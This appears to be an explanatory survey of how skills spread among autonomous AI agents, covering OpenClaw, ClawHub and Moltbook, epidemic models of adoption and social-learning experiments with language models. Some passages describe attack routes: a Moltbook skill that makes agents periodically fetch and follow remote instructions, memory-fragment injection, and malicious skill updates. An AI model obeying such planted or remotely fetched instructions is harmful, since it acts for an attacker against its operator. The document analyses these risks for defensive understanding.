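# How skills and tools spread among autonomous AI agents

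## Agent skills and the routes by which they pass between agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, running commands or sending messages. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and gives it its standing instructions. Since 2025, operators have had an easy way to give an agent a new ability, by adding a skill, which is a reusable package of written instructions that the agent reads when a task calls for them. Both people and agents can copy skills, so a procedure written for one agent can turn up in thousands of others a few days later, and a useless or harmful procedure is just as easy to copy.

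*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, reasons about it and acts, and the action produces the next observation. Much of this input is text, such as command output, web pages and messages from other agents, and any of it can contain instructions. If the model follows them, the agent picks up a new behaviour without anyone retraining the model or changing its program.

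### What a skill contains

The AI company Anthropic devised the most common format for skills and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025, so a skill written for one company's agent can also work in another's. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with the skill's name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also contain other documents, templates and scripts.

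An agent loads a skill in three stages, which the format's website, Agent Skills, calls discovery, activation and execution. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each skill it has (discovery). When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md (activation). It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed (execution). Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. When a user wants a form filled in, the agent reads SKILL.md, which refers to a second file with instructions for forms, and then reads that file. It can also run a ready-made script that extracts the form's fields, without first reading the script or the PDF.

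This lets an agent carry many skills with little overhead. It also makes the description very important, and Anthropic advises authors to take special care over it. If a skill's description never matches a task, the skill can stay installed indefinitely without the agent ever reading it.

A tool is a program or service that an agent can call, such as a web search or a function that writes a file. It makes an operation available but gives no guidance on using it well. According to Zhou and colleagues, a skill adds that guidance by specifying when to act, in what order, what to do if a step fails and how to judge the result. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) formally define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition that determines whether the skill suits the agent's situation and goal. The policy π selects the next action or calls another skill. T is the condition for stopping,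 and R is the interface through which an agent or another skill can call this one. On their account, a tool has an interface but makes no decisions. They also distinguish skills from plans, which an agent usually draws up for one session, and from stored memories of events, which record what happened rather than how to do something.

A workflow pattern is a way of organising work, such as dividing roles among several agents or having a second agent check every result. Zhou and colleagues count review checklists and analysis workflows as skills, so a pattern can spread inside a skill file. It can also spread without a file, when one agent describes how it splits up its work and another starts doing the same. This makes patterns harder to trace than skills or tools.

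The same skill file does not give every agent the same powers. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) distinguish between what a skill's text declares, what the host system permits and what the agent executes. An agent without command-line access can read a skill full of commands but cannot run them.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

Much of the evidence from live systems comes from OpenClaw and the sites built around it. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. It had several earlier names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, and took its present one at the end of January 2026. It runs on the operator's own machine, relies on an outside language model and takes requests through ordinary messaging apps.

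ClawHub is OpenClaw's registry, a public catalogue where authors publish skills and others find and install them. According to the project's documentation page *ClawHub*, anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old can publish there, and each publication creates a new numbered version. ClawHub had about 65,000 listings in June 2026.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum for agents, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups, while humans are only supposed to read. But a person can post by sending the same commands an agent would, and operators can tell their agents what to write. A Moltbook post is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

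### Four routes

Registries offer the most orderly route. OpenClaw's *Skills*, the manual page for the relevant commands, describes one command that searches the ClawHub registry and another that copies a chosen skill into the agent's workspace, where the agent finds it at its next session. A third command updates every skill installed from ClawHub, so the author of a popular skill can change it for existing adopters without persuading them to adopt it again. Registries also influence what people and agents choose. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, ClawHub's "trending" list ranks skills by installations over the past seven days, and its search gives popular skills a small advantage. One installation can therefore make another slightly more likely, even if the two agents never communicate.

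Agents also come across skills in each other's posts and messages. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which an agent reported that it could now control its operator's Android phone remotely. The human operator had installed a skill that allowed this, and the post linked to a setup guide that another agent could follow. The post alone does not show that any reader copied the setup. When a post contains the whole procedure, a reader can follow it immediately without leaving a record in any registry.

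Agents can share skills through common storage without any conversation. OpenClaw has an option that places a skill in a common directory instead of a single agent's workspace, so that one installation can serve several agents. Memory works similarly, but with a delay. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that OpenClaw keeps a kind of memory in text files that it consults as it works. The article quotes a warning from two security researchers, Sailesh Mishra and Sean P. Morgan, that an attacker could plant fragments that look harmless individually, which the agent could store and later assemble into instructions. An agent might act on Friday on something it read on Monday, and anyone who looked only at Friday's messages would miss the source.

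The remaining route is a public code repository. OpenClaw's install command accepts a repository address in place of a ClawHub name and clones the skill from there. The update command covers only skills that came from ClawHub, so a cloned skill stays the same unless someone replaces it. It therefore doesn't receive the author's later fixes or any later sabotage.

### Stages of spread and what the counters record

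"Spread" can refer to any of six events:

- **Exposure**: an agent meets a skill, or a mention of one.
- **Mention**: the agent names or describes the skill in a post or message.
- **Installation**: the agent or its operator puts the skill where the agent can load it.
- **Use**: the agent follows the skill's instructions in a task.
- **Retention**: the agent is still using the skill some time later.
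- **Passing on**: the agent causes another agent to adopt the skill.

An agent adopts a skill when it installs or uses it. Mentioning a skill does not count as adoption, and the distinction matters because mentions are public, while most use is not. These stages need not occur in a fixed order. An agent can praise a skill it has never installed, or use one directly from a post.

| Measure | Stage it captures | What it leaves open |
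|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | Mention | Whether the writer or any reader adopted the skill |
| Registry downloads | Fetching of the file, which may precede installation | Whether any agent loaded it |
| Registry install counts | Installation, for part of the population | Use and removal |
| Stars | Interest from an account holder | Whether that person read or tried the skill |
| Agents' activity logs | Use and, over a long enough period, retention | Often, where the agent first met the skill |

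ClawHub's download counts can overstate or understate how many agents fetch a skill. ClawHub counts at most one download of a skill per identity per hour, identifying downloaders by user account or, if there is none, by internet address. A script that fetches one skill every hour for a day can add 24 downloads, while fifty agents that share an address and fetch it anonymously within the same hour add one. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention, not active use, and warn that a star does not show that anybody inspected the skill.

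Install counts measure adoption more closely, but they are incomplete. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains that the installing program reports only for users who have logged in and have not switched reporting off, and that cloning from a repository does not trigger a report. Uninstalling a skill does not lower the count. A separate count of "current" installs drops only when users delete their reporting data, so it does not measure retention. ClawHub does not record individual runs. OpenClaw's usage statistics, which are off by default, show which plugins an operator has enabled, not how often the agent calls them.

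Passing a skill on is the hardest stage to observe. ClawHub's install report can include the skill's name, version, publisher and source, but it has no field for the post, message or agent that prompted the installation. To establish that one agent got a skill from another, researchers need logs that cover both agents or an experiment in which they control what each agent sees.

### What "viral" means

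A skill is viral if each adopter causes, on average, more than one further adoption. Epidemiologists call the corresponding average for a disease, in a population not previously exposed to it, the reproduction number. The definition depends on how adoptions come about rather than on their total, so a skill may be viral with forty installations or not viral with a million.

Advertising can also explain why a skill is popular. Suppose that a company promotes a skill, that 1,000 agents install it as a result, and that every ten adopters bring in two more. The first 1,000 bring in 200, those 200 bring in 40, and so on until the total levels off at about 1,250. To get more adopters, the company has to advertise again. Now suppose that ten agents install another skill without any publicity, and that each adopter brings in an average of one and a half more. This skill looks like a failure at first,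 but if the original ten count as the first round, the eleventh round takes the total past 1,700. Growth continues until the skill runs short of new agents to adopt it.

For most of that time, the advertised skill would look more successful on a chart of downloads. Either process can produce a steep curve or a sudden burst of posts. They differ in whether later adopters got the skill from earlier ones, which public counters don't record. Trending lists make the two harder to distinguish, because earlier installations raise a skill's ranking and so help cause later ones. Under the definition, those later adoptions count, provided they would not have happened without the earlier ones.

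### One file through all the stages: joining Moltbook

Moltbook spread through a skill file, which Willison reviewed on 30 January 2026, two days after the launch. Moltbook's home page invited human operators to introduce the file to their agents by sending a link with a request to read it and follow the instructions.

The next step was to install the skill, using commands in the file that create a folder among the agent's skills and download four files into it, including the SKILL.md itself and a separate file of recurring instructions. The downloads came directly from Moltbook's site, so ClawHub's counters would not have recorded them. An agent uses the skill when it carries out the file's further commands, which let it register an account, read posts, write posts and comments, and open new topic groups.

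The most unusual part of the Moltbook file was its method for getting agents to return. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a turn that the agent takes on a schedule, by default every 30 minutes, without waiting for a message from its operator. The file instructed the agent to add an entry to its heartbeat list. If four hours or more had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch the recurring instructions from Moltbook's site, follow them and note the time in its memory. An agent that complied once would keep coming back and following whatever the instructions contained that day. Willison warned that this would be dangerous if the site's owner turned malicious or an intruder took over the site.

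Willison had not installed OpenClaw, and his reading shows what a compliant agent would do, but not how many agents complied. The home page in his screenshot gives a rough idea of that number. It listed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments, so even if no agent had written more than one item, at least 7,700 had written nothing. Some of these may have joined only minutes earlier, and others may have been reading without posting. We can't tell from the registration figure how many had signed up and never returned.

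An agent's posts on Moltbook could hardly recruit new members, because most agents reading them had already joined. But to complete the registration, the operator had to confirm ownership of the agent in a public post on X. Each adoption therefore advertised Moltbook to other people, some of whom had agents. If the average new member brought in more than one other this way, the file was viral in the strict sense, with humans carrying it from one agent to the next. The count on the home page would have climbed in much the same way whether most operators came through these posts or because of press coverage and well-known commentators.

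## Mathematical models of spread and what they predict for skills

Epidemiologists also have to explain why a count is rising, and since the 1920s they have used simple mathematical models to do so. The same equations can describe the spread of a skill, with adopters in place of infected people. The models predict whether a skill will spread from a small start, how quickly, and how many agents will end up with it. But they require inputs that public counters rarely provide, and some of their assumptions fit viruses better than text files.

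### The reproduction number and its parts

A skill's reproduction number (R0) is the number of agents an adopter reaches per day (c), times the chance that each of them adopts the skill (p), times the number of days the adopter keeps passing it on (D).

R0 = c × p × D

Suppose an adopter's posts reach 20 new agents a day for ten days, and 1% of those agents adopt the skill. The adopter reaches 200 agents and recruits two of them, so R0 is 2. If adopters stop posting after four days, each reaches only 80 agents, R0 falls to 0.8 and the skill dies out. Doubling the share of readers who adopt, perhaps with a clearer description, has the same effect as doubling the audience.

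R0 describes the start of the process. Later, some of the agents an adopter reaches already have the skill, so each adopter recruits fewer. With an R0 of 2, the average number of recruits per adopter falls to 1.4 once 30% of agents have the skill, and to 1 at 50%.

The average also doesn't show how much adopters differ in the number of others they recruit. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of harmful text that passes between agents' memories, measures this variation with a dispersion parameter, k. When k is well below 1, most adopters recruit nobody and a few recruit many. With an R0 of 2, a chain that starts from a single adopter dies out about 20% of the time if adopters differ only by chance, but about 89% of the time if k is 0.1. A skill that died out once may therefore spread if someone posts it again.

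### Dropping a skill, for now or for good

In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), an agent that drops a skill can take it up again immediately. *A Generalized Model of Social and Biological Contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2005) suggests social smoking as a human parallel, since someone who has quit can restart at once.

Let i be the share of agents that currently have the skill. Each adopter recruits c × p × (1 − i) agents a day, because only the share 1 − i is still available. Each adopter also has a chance of 1/D of dropping the skill that day. The total stops changing when these two rates are equal, which happens when 1 − i = 1/(c × p × D). The right-hand side is 1/R0, so the steady share of adopters is:

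i = 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 2, half of all agents end up with the skill, and with an R0 of 1.25, a fifth do. At 1 or below, the skill disappears. The share can stay steady even while many agents drop the skill and others pick it up.

In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), dropping out is permanent. An operator might ban a skill after one bad experience, for example. Current use then rises, peaks and returns to zero, so the useful quantity is f, the share of agents that ever adopted. Over the whole episode, each adopter makes R0 contacts persuasive enough to recruit any agent still available. If these contacts fall at random across the population, each agent receives R0 × f of them on average, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0 × f). The agents that receive none are the ones that never adopt, so 1 − f = e^(−R0 × f). Rearranging gives the final-size relation:

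R0 = −ln(1 − f)/f

With an R0 of 2, about 80% of agents adopt at some point. Estimating R0 from an observed share therefore requires knowing whether that share counts every agent that has ever adopted.

| Observed share | R0 if this is the steady share of current adopters (SIS) | R0 if this is the share that ever adopted (SIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
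| 80% | 5.00 | 2.01 |

A registry's install count doesn't fall when an agent removes a skill, so it is closer to the share of agents that have ever adopted the skill than to the share that have it now. The SIS formula uses the current share, so putting the install count into it makes the skill look more contagious than it is.

Neither formula can show that a skill is contagious, because both assume that practically every adopter got the skill from an earlier one. Both therefore give a reproduction number above 1 for any share above zero. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this about the SIS formula, which it applies to mentions of tools on Moltbook. The advertised skill that levelled off at 1,250 adopters had a true reproduction number of 0.2, but in a population of 10,000 agents the SIS formula would give 1.14 and the SIR formula 1.07.

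Real agents may not fit either model neatly. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models the spread of harmful behaviour. In its model, the removed state includes sessions that an operator has quarantined or reset, and a reset session can become susceptible again. The same language model can also be "infected" in one session and susceptible in another at the same time. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to count sessions, agents or operators before using either formula.

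### From a doubling time to R0

Early in an outbreak, the growth rate is the easiest thing to measure. Calculating R0 from a doubling time also requires the generation interval, the time between an agent's adoption of a skill and the adoptions it causes.

Suppose the number of adopters doubles every 12 hours. If every adopter recruits exactly 12 hours after adopting, each must recruit two others, so R0 is 2. If the interval is two hours, six generations fit into one doubling, and R0 is only 1.12. If the interval is 48 hours, R0 is 16.

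These figures come from the formula R0 = e^(rT), where T is the generation interval and r is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, prove that this formula gives the highest possible R0 for a given growth rate and average interval. When intervals vary, early recruits speed up growth more than late ones slow it, so a lower R0 can produce the same growth. In the basic SIR model, where the intervals vary a great deal, the formula is R0 = 1 + rT, and the 48-hour case gives 3.8 instead of 16. For hepatitis C, Wallinga and Lipsitch get 2.9 from the SIR formula and 6.8 from the exponential one.

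Among agents, the interval may depend mostly on how often they are scheduled to act. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median was ten time steps whichever language model the agents used, mainly because of how often the schedule gave them turns. An OpenClaw agent that checks a forum every four hours can't pass on a new post as quickly as one that checks every 30 minutes. Checking more often could make a skill spread several times faster even if each adopter still recruited two others.

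### Simple, complex and saturating contagion

The models so far assume that the chance of adoption is the same at every contact. But an agent might ignore a skill the first time it is recommended and install it after a second agent recommends it. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough for adoption, and complex if adoption requires contact with two or more.

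Models of complex contagion distinguish the number of sources from the number of exposures. If each exposure has a chance P of leading to adoption, the chance of adoption after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. When P is 1%, an agent exposed to a skill 100 times has a 63% chance of adopting it. This is still simple contagion, because all 100 exposures could come from the same account and any one of them could be enough. In a complex contagion, repeated posts from that account would have no more effect than the first one.

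Centola and Macy give several reasons why people wait for more sources before adopting something, and two apply easily to agents. One is credibility. Doctors, for example, were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. The other is that some innovations become more worthwhile as others adopt them, as a skill for exchanging messages in a new format would. But an agent that follows any instruction it reads needs only one exposure. The same population could therefore spread a malicious instruction as a simple contagion and a costly new tool as a complex one.

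*Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004) combines both kinds of contagion in one model. At each step, everyone meets one other individual at random. If that individual is infected, they pass on a "dose" with probability p. Everyone remembers the doses from their last T meetings and adopts when the total reaches a personal threshold. The population's behavior depends on T, the share P1 that would adopt after one dose, and the share P2 that would adopt after two.

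If P1 is at least half of P2, the second dose adds no more than the first did. The contagion then spreads like an ordinary epidemic, and if p is high enough, even a tiny initial group can lead to wide adoption. If P1 is less than half of P2, the outcome can depend on how many have the contagion at the start. In one of their examples, it died out when 17.4% of the population started with it, but 90% eventually caught it when 17.5% did. If P1 is also below 1/T, a contagion that starts with a small group always dies out, however high p is.

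A skill that 2% of agents would adopt after one recommendation and 15% after two can spread from a few adopters only if agents remember enough of their contacts. If they remember the last ten, 1/T is 10%, which is above 2%, so the skill can't spread. If they remember the last hundred, 1/T is 1%, and the skill can spread, provided that more than half of the contacts with adopters result in a recommendation. Giving agents lasting memory could therefore help spread skills that few agents adopt after a single recommendation, even if the agents become no more trusting.

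In saturating contagion, each further exposure adds less to the chance of adoption than the one before. This kind of contagion belongs to the ordinary epidemic class, so it needs no critical mass, and an author gains more by reaching new agents than by repeating the message to the same ones. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports this pattern for phrases on Moltbook. However, a flattening curve is weak evidence of anything unusual, because independent exposures also produce one. If each exposure has a 10% chance of persuading an agent, the second adds 9 percentage points and the third adds 8.1, because fewer agents are left to persuade.

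The number of sources needed also affects which connections matter. A single agent that belongs to two otherwise separate groups can carry a simple contagion between them. Centola and Macy argue that if adoption takes two sources, the groups need a "wide bridge" of several links, and that replacing local links with random long ones can stop the spread. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds instead that long links speed the spread when individuals occasionally adopt before reaching their threshold, because a few early adoptions at the far end of these links can start new local clusters. This second model may suit language models better, since they usually generate text with some randomness and two identical agents can respond differently to the same recommendation.

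### Hubs

Agents also differ in how many others they are connected to. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied hubs, the nodes with far more links than average, to explain why some computer viruses persist. Records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 showed that strains that survived their first two months often lasted many more at very low levels, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Standard theory predicted instead that a virus would either die out or infect a sizeable share of computers, unless its spreading rate was barely above the threshold.

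Let λ be the spreading rate along one link, relative to the rate of recovery. If every node has k links, R0 is λ × k, and the infection persists when λ exceeds 1/k. When nodes have different numbers of links, the threshold is the average of k divided by the average of k². Squaring gives more weight to hubs, which are more likely to catch the infection because they have many links, and can then pass it on through all of them. In a network of 1,000 agents with ten links each, the threshold is 0.1. If 990 agents have five links and the other ten have 505, the average is still ten, but the threshold drops to about 0.004.

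In the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the number of links per node varies more as the network grows, and the threshold approaches zero. An infection with a very low spreading rate can therefore survive, though in only a few nodes. With an average of six links per node and a spreading rate (λ) of 0.05, their approximate formula gives an infected share of about a quarter of one percent. If every node had six links, the same infection would die out.

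Later work limits this result. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that a finite network has a threshold above zero. According to *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), when links are fixed, the SIS threshold vanishes even in networks with less extreme hubs, but the SIR threshold does not.

For skills, a more practical objection is that the argument assumes links work in both directions. An agent with 10,000 readers may read very little. It can pass a skill to many others but is no more likely than they are to pick one up, so half of the hub's advantage disappears. Dodds and Watts also suggest that the most easily influenced individuals may affect the outcome more than the most influential ones, because they adopt after a single exposure.

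### Copying can spread without helping

None of these models includes the quality of a skill. The anthropologist Alan Rogers addressed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), with a thought experiment that became known as Rogers' paradox. He imagined a species in a changing environment, where one behaviour is right at any given time. Some individuals work out the right behaviour, though the effort of learning it reduces their fitness, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

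Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 1, that working it out subtracts 0.5, that copying subtracts nothing, and that the environment is disturbed in one generation out of ten. Individual learners always gain 0.5. The first copier gains 0.9, because almost everyone available to copy has recently checked the environment. Copying therefore spreads, but copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and more of what they learn is out of date. In Rogers' equations, their gain is (1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)), where p is the share of copiers and u the chance of a disturbance. When 89% of the population copies, this gain falls to 0.5 and copying stops spreading. Everyone then gains the same as if nobody had ever copied.

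An agent that installs a skill for a web service likewise doesn't have to figure out the service itself. If the service changes when nearly all agents rely on copied skills, few will be working out a correct version. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that a skill still works.

The paradox depends on copiers who never check what they copy. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, propose a solution where individuals copy first and learn for themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. Agents could do this by testing a skill before relying on it, though testing takes time and computing power.

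*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) compared many more strategies in a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize. The 104 entries controlled simulated agents that could choose among 100 behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round, an agent could discover a behaviour by itself, observe one that another agent was using, or use one it already knew, and only the last of these earned a payoff. The winning entry learned almost entirely by copying, although theory had predicted that a mixture of discovery and copying would do best. It also gave less weight to older information. The other leading entries also tended to copy heavily, and to learn mainly when payoffs dropped.

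Copying did well in the tournament because agents generally used the best behaviour they knew, so others had already filtered the behaviours an observer saw. A skill registry filters much less, because a skill can be published or recommended in a post without anyone having used it successfully. The tournament's result applies best where an agent can see which skills others keep using and how well they work.

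The tournament's copying errors were also useful, because an agent that miscopied a behaviour sometimes stumbled on one that nobody had tried. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell and colleagues, 2011) reports that without such errors, heavier copying was associated with lower average payoffs. Skill files normally copy perfectly, so someone has to do deliberate work to produce new variants. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tournament in which agents could also spend time improving a behaviour. Improving generally wasn't worthwhile, and once the population had highly refined behaviours, simple copiers thrived. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) found a similar tension between copying and discovery in populations of language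 models.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The basic epidemic models assume that each contact succeeds or fails independently, but agents that run the same language model with similar instructions may all react alike. A 1% adoption rate could mean that two of every 200 agents adopt a skill, or that one wording in a hundred works on all 200 and the other 99 work on none. If each adopter reaches 200 agents, R0 is 2 in both cases, but the second produces long quiet periods and sudden mass adoption. The second case also helps an attacker, who can test wordings privately on one copy of the model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats independence only as a baseline and argues that R0 has to be estimated separately for each deployment.

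When agents in a population run different models, R0 can be calculated from a table of how many adopters of each type one adopter recruits, which epidemiologists call a next-generation matrix. For example, if an agent running model A recruits 1.5 other A agents and 0.1 B agents, while a B agent recruits 0.1 A agents and 0.3 B agents, R0 is about 1.5, because most adopters soon run model A, where the skill spreads well. A simple average over the two types gives only one recruit per adopter, which would wrongly suggest that the skill barely holds steady.

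Skills can also change after installation. The author of a ClawHub skill can publish a new version that existing adopters receive when they update, whereas a virus that mutates in one patient still has to infect the next person. Suppose that 5,000 agents have a harmless skill that is dying out, with an R0 of 0.5. If a new version includes instructions to recommend it and raises R0 to 2, the next round could add 10,000 adopters, as long as enough agents remain available. An R0 estimated the day before the update would not have predicted this growth. Unlike a vaccine, a repair can reach thousands of agents at once through the same channel.

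A registry can also reach agents that have no contact with any adopter. In the SIS model, suppose R0 is 0.5 and adopters keep a skill for ten days on average. If the skill spreads only between agents, it disappears. If 1% of the remaining agents also adopt it each day from a registry's front page, the share of adopters settles at about 15%. The skill no longer has a threshold below which it dies out, and blocking messages between agents would reduce its use without ending it.

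Agents may also arrive at the same skill independently. Two agents with the same model and task can write nearly identical procedures without either having seen the other's, and the release of a new service can prompt hundreds to do so in the same week. The resulting adoption curve can look just like one produced by contagion. Zerhoudi and colleagues name similar prompts as a possible explanation of their own data. Copying is more likely than independent invention if hundreds of files share an arbitrary detail, such as an odd variable name or the same mistake in a command. This evidence is weaker when the agents share a model, because they may then produce the same details independently.

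## Experiments in which agents copy useful skills from one another

In experiments, researchers can separate copying from independent invention by running the same population again with copying switched off. Jha and colleagues did this with populations of language models, first in a simple game and then with skill files. They asked whether agents that can copy do better than the same number of agents working alone, after accounting for the resources every agent used to learn.

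### A game with 25 options

The game is a "bandit", named after the slot machine. Each of 25 options has its own average payoff, but individual payoffs vary at random, so an agent has to try an option several times to learn how good it is. Ten agents play for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent may look at one other agent's last choice and payoff, and must then choose an option itself. It can write up to 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words) per round, and this limit covers both its reasoning about whom to watch and its own choice. Unused tokens don't carry over, and an agent that runs out before choosing earns nothing.

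Jha and colleagues first checked that watching others could help, using hand-written rules instead of language models. The solo rule picks the option with the highest estimated payoff plus a bonus, which is larger for options the agent has rarely tried. The copying rule applies the same formula twice, first to decide whether to watch a particular peer or nobody, and then to pick an option. Over 100 rounds, agents using the copying rule each gained 25.7 more than agents using the solo rule, mainly because they found good options sooner. That is about 0.26 more per round, while the best option in a typical game yields about 3.8.

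Three language models showed no such gain. When they could watch their peers, total earnings rose by 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.0% for Ministral-3-14B, and fell by 20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Earnings per token fell by 30%, 42% and 52% respectively. Only the 52% fall for GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the evidence of harm is firm only for that model. Jha and colleagues also found no clear benefit for any of the three when they compared populations at equal spending.

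In 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the option a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than any it had found by itself. But the agents then settled on these options and stopped trying others, so the population explored much less. This is the tension behind Rogers' paradox. Qwen agents that could watch peers made a choice in only 81% of rounds, against 98% for Qwen agents on their own, because long deliberation about whether and whom to watch could use up their token budget.

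Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately. The first fix reserved half of the tokens for the final choice, which raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by almost 20 percentage points. The second fix barred agents from watching in a random 15% of their turns and made them choose an option they had neither tried nor seen, as long as one remained. With this fix, GPT-OSS agents used a wider range of options. Neither fix made the social populations reliably better than solo populations playing under the same rule.

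One reason is that these rules can also help solo agents. Forced exploration raised earnings by about 1.03 per round for Ministral's solo agents but by only 0.33 for its social agents, which also failed to complete their turns more often than before. With half the tokens reserved, GPT-OSS still did worse with peers than without. Jha and colleagues conclude that a good social learner also has to weigh what it has seen against what it has found, and that neither more tokens nor more exploration is enough for it to do this.

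In a variation with practically unlimited options, all three models discovered fewer options when they could watch peers. GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 more per round (standard error 0.47) than it did without watching peers while payoffs stayed fixed, so a loss of variety can be harmless for a while. The gain almost vanished when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

The other variation used eight ready-made skill files for scheduling jobs. At first, agents could get better files only from their peers, and agents with peers did better than solo agents. Once solo agents could also fetch any of the eight files, most of this advantage disappeared. Watching other agents may likewise add little if every agent can already search the same registry.

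### Copying and revising skill files

In the main experiment, agents could improve skills as well as copy them. The experiment used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and IFBench, a benchmark in which each answer has to satisfy several requirements that a program can check. For each model and condition, Jha and colleagues ran six populations of five agents. All agents began with the same skill file and, after a starting round, had 49 rounds to learn.

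In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one on 100 training examples, or leave its collection unchanged. Social agents could instead copy the skill a peer had last used, along with its training score. A program called OpenEvolve produced and scored the revisions, but the agent decided when to revise and which skill to use. Jha and colleagues then measured accuracy on 200 other examples, counting an answer as correct only if it met every requirement.

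| Result | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds that social agents spent copying | 35.9% | 8.4% |
| Accuracy gain from peers at equal token cost | +0.14 ± 0.35 points | +0.98 ± 0.85 points |
| Average accuracy gain over the run | +0.19 ± 0.59 points | +1.31 ± 0.61 points |
| Accuracy gain at the end | −0.58 ± 0.88 points | +0.95 ± 1.15 points |
| Surviving lineages with copying | 1 | 2.3 |
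| Surviving lineages without copying | 4.8 | 5 |

The ± figures are standard errors. At equal token use, neither model showed a statistically significant gain. For a copied skill, token use includes the tokens that the original discoverer used.

GLM populations improved sooner when agents could copy skills from one another, although the solo populations largely caught up. With copying, GPT-OSS populations used about a third fewer learning tokens, because agents often copied a skill instead of writing a revision. Part of this reduction came from the experiment's design, which required a test on 100 examples for every revision but not for copying.

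GLM's agents did most of their copying early, so Jha and colleagues tested whether that explained their faster improvement. They gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, either all within the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. When the chances were spread out, GLM finished 2.4 points higher than when they came early, and 3.0 points above its solo populations (with a standard error of 1.1). The results for GPT-OSS were in the same direction but were not significant. GLM agents that copied early often received nothing new, since about 21% of the files they received were still the one that every agent had started with, compared with about 4% when copying was spread out.

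Two simple rules again did well. One chose at random between revising a skill and copying from some peer, and the other estimated which source was likely to be best. Both used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents under OpenEvolve's full control, with final accuracy within about one point. The second rule had no clear advantage over the first. Copying may have spread the best skills so quickly that it no longer mattered much whom an agent copied.

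The agents built on each other's work. Among the skills that GPT-OSS agents used at the end, 83% had a history that included a revision that another agent had copied and an agent had then revised again. For GLM agents, the figure was 57%. But almost all of this work started from a few early discoveries. Jha and colleagues define a lineage as all the skills descended from one first revision of the starting file. In the GPT-OSS populations, all five final skills belonged to a single lineage on average. Skills in one lineage can differ a lot, but they may share any uncorrected mistake from the first revision.

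A loss of lineages doesn't prove that the agents picked out the best one. If each agent switched to a random peer's skill as often as the GPT-OSS agents copied, five lineages would shrink to one in about nine rounds on average. At GLM's copying rate, it would take about 38. Chance alone could explain much of the loss in groups this small. With 10,000 agents and GPT-OSS's copying rate, the same random process would take about 28,000 rounds, but variety could disappear much faster on a real platform if most agents copied from the same popular source.

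Jha and colleagues tested only a few models and one instruction-following benchmark. All the agents in a population ran the same model and drew their tasks from the same source. They could not revise the prompts that guided their decisions about copying, and they kept only their latest observation in full. The results therefore do not show whether copying helps when agents have different experience to share.

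### Pooling experience from many users

A central system can also collect what many agents have learned and send improved skills back to all of them. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for OpenClaw agents. It records each user's sessions, including the agent's actions and any error messages, and groups them by the skills used. A language model then compares successful and failed sessions, and can revise a skill, write a new one or change nothing.

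Each night, the system tests each candidate skill once for all users, comparing it with the current version on that day's tasks. If the new version does better, every user's agent gets it the next morning. Users don't have to do anything. Their agents never communicate, so the reproduction number doesn't describe this kind of spread.

Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days, with agents running on Qwen3-Max. They reported results for four of the six categories in the WildClawBench benchmark. Scores rose from 54.0% to 60.3% in social interaction, from 22.7% to 34.5% in search, from 11.6% to 21.8% in creative work and from 24% to 32% in safety.

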